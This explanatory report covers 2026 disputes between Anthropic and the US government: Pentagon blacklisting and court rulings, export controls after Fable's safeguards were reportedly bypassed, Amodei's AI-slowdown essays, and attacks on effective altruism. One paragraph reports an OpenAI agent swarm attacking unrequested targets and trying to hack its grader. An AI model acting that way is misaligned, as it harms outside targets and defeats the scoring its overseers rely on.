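Lin's final ruling went against the government on nearly everything. She first examined the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of another declaration a week later. By then Anthropic had explained that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and so cannot alter the model or switch it off. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

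The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, and that the government admitted Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models. That left the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic in particular. The memo based that distrust largely on the company's public statements. Michael had complained about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its use of the talks for public relations.

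Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth raised that label only after the argument had become public. She also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying them, or told the company the day after the designation that a deal was close.

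The procedure was also faulty. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote this one while negotiating with Anthropic. The law permits the label only when no milder measure is reasonably available, yet nobody had recorded considering any. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not argued it well enough. She also repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was pleased and wanted to work "productively with the government" (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

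In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is the best objection to her ruling. Testing can show how a model behaves in the situations the testers thought of, but it cannot rule out that a supplier has trained the model to behave differently in one they missed. Lin replied, in effect, that the same is true of every AI company and that the government had shown no reason to suspect Anthropic.

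#### The Washington ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act, two to one. Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it; Trump had appointed both. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May they had questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic. The filers included 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

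The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product even with good intentions, and that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's conduct through training. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that, in Katsas's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might train a future version to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered lawful and had paid for. Anthropic had no remote switch, but this did not settle the matter, because the military would need new versions and could not use systems "trapped in amber".

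Karen Henderson, a judge appointed by the first President Bush, dissented. She argued that because the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", the word must also mean something deceptive and deliberately subversive. Anthropic had been open about its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Katsas's interpretation does seem too broad. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and nearly all train them to refuse something, so his reading would let the Pentagon exclude almost any developer. He would presumably answer that Congress meant to give the secretary that discretion.

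The rulings' interpretations of the two laws are compatible. Katsas said that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law. But the rulings conflict on free speech, because Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, regardless of what it had said about AI safety.

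Evidence supports both accounts. The ultimatum of 24 February supports the Pentagon's, because Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed and did not ask it to stop criticising him. Lin answered that government lawyers had since said they would fear tampering whatever the contract allowed, so signing might not have saved the company. The posts of 27 February support Anthropic's account. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why Hegseth tried to forbid private companies from dealing with Anthropic at all. The refusal probably started the dispute, and anger at the company's public stance probably made the punishment so broad.

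The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling still blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides asked for that appeal to wait until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

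### Mythos and the thaw in April

The government was becoming interested in Anthropic's next model while government lawyers were calling the company a danger. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers acquired similar tools. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand.

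The next day, 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's label. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". Around the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use the model, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

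Lin later treated this as further proof that officials did not believe their own warnings. That was a reasonable inference, and the government gave her no other explanation. Still, a model that can find hidden flaws in the government's networks may be useful enough for an agency to use it despite doubts about the seller. The Pentagon did not relent, and on 3 June Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request that he reconsider the designation.

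### The export control directive of June

The next dispute was over the safeguards on an Anthropic model, not the military's terms. Anthropic had by then produced two versions of its most capable model. Mythos was for approved users, and Fable, which had stronger safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking, was for general release. In June, reports emerged of a way around Fable's safeguards. These were the main difference between the two versions, so anyone who got past them might have something close to Mythos.

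The Commerce Department responded with an export control directive that restricted foreign nationals' access to both models. American export rules cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as well as sending it abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users in other countries. It would have needed to know the nationality of every customer, and of every employee of a corporate customer, which online services do not normally record. As a result, the directive cut off access to the models for everyone, including Americans.

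The government had a more recognisable security concern this time than in February. Officials could point to a specific weakness in one product, and Anthropic itself had said that the abilities its safeguards restricted were dangerous if misused. But the remedy was crude, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and people who had been using the model for defence also lost access while it was unavailable.

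Trump played the matter down almost at once, telling Axios on 19 June that Anthropic had been a threat "a week ago, maybe". The Commerce Department has since lifted the controls, so this dispute was much shorter than the one with the Pentagon. Trump's remark did not change the government's position in court. On 24 July its lawyers filed another brief defending the designation. Michael criticised the company again that month, and on 30 July government lawyers appeared before Lin to defend the measures, which she struck down in August.

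### Which dispute Trump meant in September

Trump did not explain what he had stopped "Dario" from doing. He is least likely to have meant the argument with Sacks, since the government took no action in it and California's act became law.

The February dispute is the most obvious candidate for what Trump meant, though it fits his description badly. He had ordered the ban himself, and his "perfect little angel" jibe resembles his and Hegseth's earlier posts about a sanctimonious company trying to dictate to the military. But in February Anthropic was refusing to let its product be used for surveillance and autonomous killing, and the government wanted fewer limits on AI. The "bad" thing Trump said he had stopped would have to be the company's attempt to impose terms on the armed forces. Lin had also struck down the ban eighteen days before Trump posted, so he would have been taking credit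 for a measure that a court had just declared unlawful.

Trump's words fit the June dispute better. Fable's safeguards had reportedly failed, the government intervened, and access stopped until the problem had passed. "Potentially bad" fairly describes a model that hackers might have misused, and it resembles the "maybe" in his answer to Axios. Trump may well have been thinking of both disputes, or only remembering in general that he had beaten Anthropic. If he meant June, he was taking credit for an order that treated an AI model as a danger in itself.

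The record is less clear about his motives. Harsh measures against Anthropic repeatedly came within days of friendly contact: Michael's hopeful email the morning after the designation, the White House talks in April, and the dinner in September, two days after the government won in Washington. One explanation is that the administration used threats to bargain and never thought the company was a real danger. Hegseth's ultimatum, with its deadline and two contradictory threats, looks very much like bargaining.

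The administration included several offices with different needs. The Pentagon wanted to be rid of Anthropic's terms, the agencies responsible for computer security wanted Mythos, and the Commerce Department was worried about who else might get it. Their actions could have conflicted without anyone planning it. Lin found that Trump and Hegseth retaliated against Anthropic in February and March, when the dispute was about military contracts, but the D.C. Circuit did not share that finding. The finding makes it more plausible that Trump attacked Amodei in September because he resented being contradicted, but it is not direct evidence of that, and Amodei's essay had just given Trump a new reason to attack him.

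## Amodei's proposal to slow AI development and Anthropic's response to the attacks

Amodei published the essay that angered Trump, which is about 3,800 words long, on his own website. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes him as writing in a personal capacity, although he used the essay to announce a commitment by Anthropic. Very little of the essay binds the company, and most of the plan depends on rival companies, the American government and ultimately China.

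### Why Amodei changed his mind

Others had called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking. Studying them to prepare for dangerous AI would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a lot about how alignment succeeds and fails. He believes that if a slowdown gained even a year or two before AI became critically capable, and companies spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

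In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he also asked AI companies to slow down, for two reasons that both dated from the summer.

One of Amodei's concerns was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the start of the summer, mostly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that models would improve faster than researchers could learn to understand and control them.

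The other was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader", the system that scored its work. The damage was small, but Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned and more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and that every frontier lab should behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its fault.

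Amodei's worry depended on three conditions and was not a forecast. Models would have to keep improving at roughly the summer's rate, alignment would have to make no progress, and a company would have to lose control of a swarm again. The timing explains his urgency, since six months after the essay is March 2027 and Congress rarely passes a major law that fast.

### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

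The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee. Amodei's example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help judge the alignment of models during training. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that at Anthropic the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

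The later steps depend on this one, because no company will slow down on a competitor's word alone. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other labs. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is doing what it said it would do, but their presence does not itself slow development.

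In the second step, frontier labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some of the necessary talks risky, so Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted governments only to permit the talks, not to take part in them. Trump could obstruct this step by withholding that permission.

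The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", with proper attention to how to verify it. In the July petition, more than 1,300 lab employees, by the think tank IFP's count, had already asked Washington to prepare for pacing AI development through international coordination.

Amodei also promised that a coordinated slowdown would let the labs do this work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead. That promise makes the plan easier for a company to accept, but it also gave his critics grounds to object, since a slowdown on those terms would keep the leading companies ahead of their rivals.

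### How far the other companies went

Altman went furthest, agreeing in a post "that we need to pace the frontier", calling the evaluators a great idea and promising that OpenAI would have them too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Gibson reports that Altman also told his staff the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools. OpenAI had delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards, but it was already training a more powerful successor.

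On 14 September, the day of Trump's posts, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The talks therefore probably began before Amodei published his essay. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Stan notes that they did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

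Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his old view that very capable AI is more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons. His support helped politically because he was hard to dismiss as a partisan enemy of Trump, but Constantin reports no commitment from him on evaluators or anything else.

The evidence about Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is weaker. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile blog post, lists him among those who agreed within hours but does not quote him. Lehane's confirmation is better evidence that Hassabis's company was taking part, though it does not show how much slowing Google would accept.

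Microsoft's code of conduct is less closely related to the calls for a slowdown, because a company can follow such a code while building new models as fast as before. But Microsoft too was acknowledging that controlling AI is a problem, on the day that Trump called the danger a hoax.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web covered the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal, which was not yet an agreement, is closer to Amodei's second step than anything either company had offered in September.

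### The charge that Anthropic is racing

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, seven months before its chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

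Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, had objected in September on grounds of self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, with two straight profitable quarters and a claim to a potential $30 trillion market. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he added that Amodei was very worried and yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman, by comparison, had put off OpenAI's listing.

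Karpf also attacked the comparison with banks. A bank takes its supervisor seriously because a government can punish it, but the evaluators at Anthropic have no such backing. Their right to publish gives them some leverage, especially over a company that benefits from its reputation for safety. But Anthropic invited them in, and no law would stop it from asking them to leave.

Trent, more cynically, calls "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", meaning that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. He treats talk of existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. That would explain why the essay appeared a few weeks before a share sale. It is harder to reconcile with the July petition, which Amodei signed alongside employees of competing labs, and with the coordination that OpenAI confirmed, because companies do not usually help to promote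 a rival.

Amodei gave his fullest answer on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the probability of disaster from AI depends on how companies build it, rather than being fixed, so a careful company can reduce the total risk by taking part. He calls this the "Race to the Top". For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

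He admits that the approach works better for the leading company, even though staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do the right thing, and has also made many mistakes. He calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and AI's benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

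The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the labs closely, accepts that some of this works. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that Anthropic runs two races at once and draws other companies into both. He thinks even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate, in which case spreading it does little to make up for speeding up the technology. On the claim of sacrifice, he says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

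Dropping a promise to pause alone is consistent with asking everyone to pause together. A company that expects its rivals to carry on will see little use in stopping by itself, but it may sincerely want an agreement that would change their behaviour. But unlike the September plan, the promise had the advantage of not depending on anyone else. If companies never agree to coordinate, Anthropic's safeguard is its own judgement about when to stop, and Amodei has set out no test that outsiders could use to tell when that point has arrived.

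### Anthropic's silence after Trump's posts

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic seems to have answered Trump's posts directly, on 14 September or later that month. Trump's accusation was so vague that any reply would have meant guessing which dispute he meant and arguing about it in public with the president.

Anthropic has not explained its silence, but its situation suggests other reasons for caution. American securities rules limit what a company may say in public while it prepares to sell shares. The D.C. Circuit had yet to rule on the Pentagon's label. Amodei also needed the administration's goodwill for the second step of his plan, and trading insults would not have helped him get it.

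Meanwhile, Anthropic continued with the plan. It kept talking with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by late November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also continued to fight the Pentagon in court, where its lawyers could answer the government's accusations at length.

Amodei's writing about the benefits of AI is the nearest thing to a public reply to Trump's attacks. He opened both of his essays with the diseases he hopes AI will cure. In September he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In November he recalled that he had moved from biology into AI because he expected it to speed up medical research. These openings would have surprised a reader who knew him only from Trump's posts, but Mowshowitz finds them frustrating because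 Amodei asserts that everything can turn out well without arguing for it.

### The dinner of 27 September

Trump had hosted a state dinner at the White House the week before, probably the one for Xi Jinping, who made a state visit that month. Altman and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, were at Trump's side. Amodei missed the dinner because of a scheduling conflict. Trump later personally invited him to a private dinner, according to one of Curi and Caputo's sources.

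Anthropic had considered asking for such a meeting months earlier. A senior official told Axios that some people had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. During the week of the invitation, Trump's allies were sending the White House talking points about Amodei's ties to effective altruism, and *Saturday Night Live* made fun of his personality and his views on safety. That Friday, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's label.

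Before the dinner, a White House official told Axios in a general statement that America would lead the world in "Super Intelligence" while protecting consumers and encouraging innovation. In the passages Axios quoted, the official mentioned neither Amodei nor a slowdown. Curi and Caputo quote nobody from Anthropic, but they thought the meeting itself was enormously valuable to the company because this administration follows the president's moods and personal relationships so closely.

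Trump later confirmed that the dinner had taken place and repeated his opposition to a slowdown. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported the dinner alongside Amodei's warnings about the "exponential growth" of AI and his call for safeguards, which Trump had rejected. The reports contain few details of the two men's conversation.

On Tuesday 29 September, Amodei met Trump and other industry leaders at the White House, in the large meeting that Speaker Johnson had proposed two weeks earlier. Musk, Brockman, Pichai, Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also attended, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight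 by company boards. The six executives TechSpot names, including Amodei, come from six different companies, so Anthropic was very likely one of the signatories.

Trump also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The official who spoke to Axios before the dinner had already been using the term.

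The accord was a modest gain for Amodei. He later wrote that it recommended industry-wide steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. Trump, who had said on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, was now endorsing audits. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On that reading, Trump accepted only the part of Amodei's plan that does not slow anyone down.

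The dinner probably did not produce the accord. Trump and Johnson had arranged the Tuesday meeting before Amodei arrived on Sunday, and an agreement among six companies takes longer than two days to draft. The dinner may have affected how Trump, who had been calling Amodei a fake angel two weeks earlier, treated him at the meeting.

### October to December

Trump made no concessions on the two steps that Anthropic could not take alone. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though his summit with Xi had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei praised it for this in November. The hotline is compatible with Trump's refusal because governments can warn each other about accidents without agreeing to slow AI development.

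The AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, and administration officials called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Trent made the same accusation, and David Sacks had made it against Anthropic in milder words a year before. Law360 describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked in September for a narrow one.

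The dinner did not settle Anthropic's existing conflicts with federal agencies. The Pentagon kept its label on the company, and in October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a consumer protection inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI. The share sale still went ahead. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion.

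#### The argument over human control

On 25 November, six days after the listing, Amodei faced a different accusation from Trump's. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI and thought that in many cases it should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-or-death decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

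Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs a society and one that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek noted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

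His distinction holds for clear cases such as a self-driving car, whose passenger stops steering but keeps the right to vote. It helps less when officials or managers follow an AI's advice so regularly that their approval becomes a formality. It also answers a charge about what Amodei himself wants, whereas Axios had reported on his staff's views. Still, he replied quickly and publicly this time, which he had not done in September. The share sale was over, and the criticism concerned his beliefs rather than a quarrel with the president.

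#### The second essay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had planned to begin pretraining in November and would now begin in January. Ortutay reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. The company also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones.

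These were the first steps by which Anthropic slowed itself down. The next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) published estimates of their effect from the AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI development. The group estimated that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers would keep working in the meantime. Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The model behind these estimates has many uncertain assumptions, but the results make clear that delaying training by six weeks slows AI progress by less than six weeks.

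Amodei wanted Congress to require much more of everyone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he presented the essay as a second part to the September one. In it he set out five principles for a law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
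- Government agencies, or testers whom they license, would examine the models.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had done voluntarily.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models.
- The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

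The third principle partly answers Karpf, because evaluators required by law would have government backing. The fourth is the most direct response to the fear of AI that builds its own successors. The use of AI in AI research ranges from writing routine code to designing a whole new model with no human involved. Amodei wants to keep companies away from the fully automated end of that range, without banning all use of AI in research. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, most of which, on these figures, would have to come from the fifth principle.

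Lifland's group supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period, but it doubts that the fifth can achieve so much. Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a model is safe enough, so each decision to block one would be a disputed judgement. The group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which an inspector can measure. It also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead. Critics on this side mainly disagree with Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small" without a halt.

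The essay is friendlier to the administration in its tone than in its proposals. Amodei wrote approvingly of the White House accord and the hotline. But he also wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, the opposite of what the administration had sought in 2025. He added that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued when their carelessness causes harm.

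Amodei also wrote that any decision to block a model should follow a well-defined procedure, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In June the Commerce Department had cut off everyone's access to Mythos and Fable with a single directive. Amodei proposed giving the government a lasting power to block companies' models, including Anthropic's, provided that it also had rules for using that power.

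## The campaign by Trump's allies against effective altruism

On 14 September, Trump blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for the alarm about AI without saying who belonged to it. The same day, the Pentagon pointed to effective altruism, a movement few Americans had heard of. It posted a picture on X of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "Americanism, not effective altruism". Ten days later, Axios reported that White House staff were circulating a memo in which a Trump adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement.

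### The movement and its money

Effective altruism was inspired by a thought experiment in a 1972 essay by Peter Singer, which he retells in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). Anyone who walked past a child drowning in a shallow pond would jump in, even if it ruined a pair of shoes. Singer argues that people in rich countries are always in a similar position, because a cheap medicine or a bed net can save a child's life elsewhere. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least 10 percent of their income to the most effective charities, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The movement's name came later, and Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) quotes an October 2011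 email in which MacAskill asked colleagues for a better term than "do-gooder".

Some members then extended the reasoning to people who do not yet exist. If future people matter as much as living ones, and there could be vastly more of them, then slightly reducing the chance of human extinction may do more good than distributing bed nets. Supporters of this view, called longtermism, focused on pandemics, nuclear war and above all AI. The view appealed to people in the technology industry. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) says that the movement found its most loyal audience in San Francisco and that many of OpenAI's early safety staff were adherents. Voters were less receptive. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that the movement's first political candidate, Carrick Flynn, lost a Democratic primary in Oregon that year, and that many people there found his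 concern with future disasters far-fetched.

Most of the movement's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its largest total yet, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, breaks down about $840 million of that year's grants. Nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development, which includes the malaria nets that the movement first became known for.

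Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor and for a time the movement's best-known member. He had met MacAskill over lunch in 2012 and taken him as a moral adviser, according to Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). FTX collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) notes that many effective altruists stopped using the name after that. This makes it harder to tell who belongs to the movement today.

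### From Sacks's posts to the Pentagon's

David Sacks had been making the case against effective altruism for years. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with a billion dollars of "propaganda money". He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their funding to Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the argument in detail.

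Others took up the theme in 2026, months before the September posts repeated it. Hegseth mocked Anthropic's "defective altruism" during the contract dispute. By April, super PACs (political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums) were calling the AI safety community "doomers" and accusing it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the super PACs' backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Humans First, a group led by the longtime Trump supporter Amy Kremer, was the conservative face of a campaign launched by effective altruists.

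The Pentagon's post of 14 September came from the account of its chief technology officer, Emil Michael. He said on Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Michael had his own reasons to be angry with Anthropic, since Judge Lin had sharply criticized his memo against the company less than three weeks earlier.

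Sacks repeated his charge about the "Doomer Industrial Complex" that week. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Coxon's colleagues endorsed him quickly, which could look like planning but would also be expected if many of them already shared his fears in private, as he had claimed.

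By 17 September the posts had become a pattern. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Conservative commentators followed. On 18 September the website HotAir ran a column titled *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026). The financial claim has some basis, because FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, a stake its bankruptcy administrators later sold. But Amodei and his colleagues had founded the company the year before, so Bankman-Fried was at most an early backer.

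On Saturday 19 September Trump promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the AI industry and announced that he would create an "AI Force". His own complaints that week were about "doom", data centres and China, while his officials and allies blamed effective altruism.

Effective altruism was a convenient target. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an unlikely marriage of convenience, and many of Trump's voters distrust the technology industry. Attacking effective altruists lets the administration side with AI investors while still campaigning against rich Californians whose ideas can seem strange. Nolan and Forlini think the attacks are also meant to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

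### The White House memo

The memo shifted the attack from the movement to Amodei. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that an unnamed political adviser to Trump, who does not work for the White House, wrote the memo with the president in mind, and that it began to circulate in the White House in the week of 21 September. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with America First, and others called him an easy foil because of his politics.

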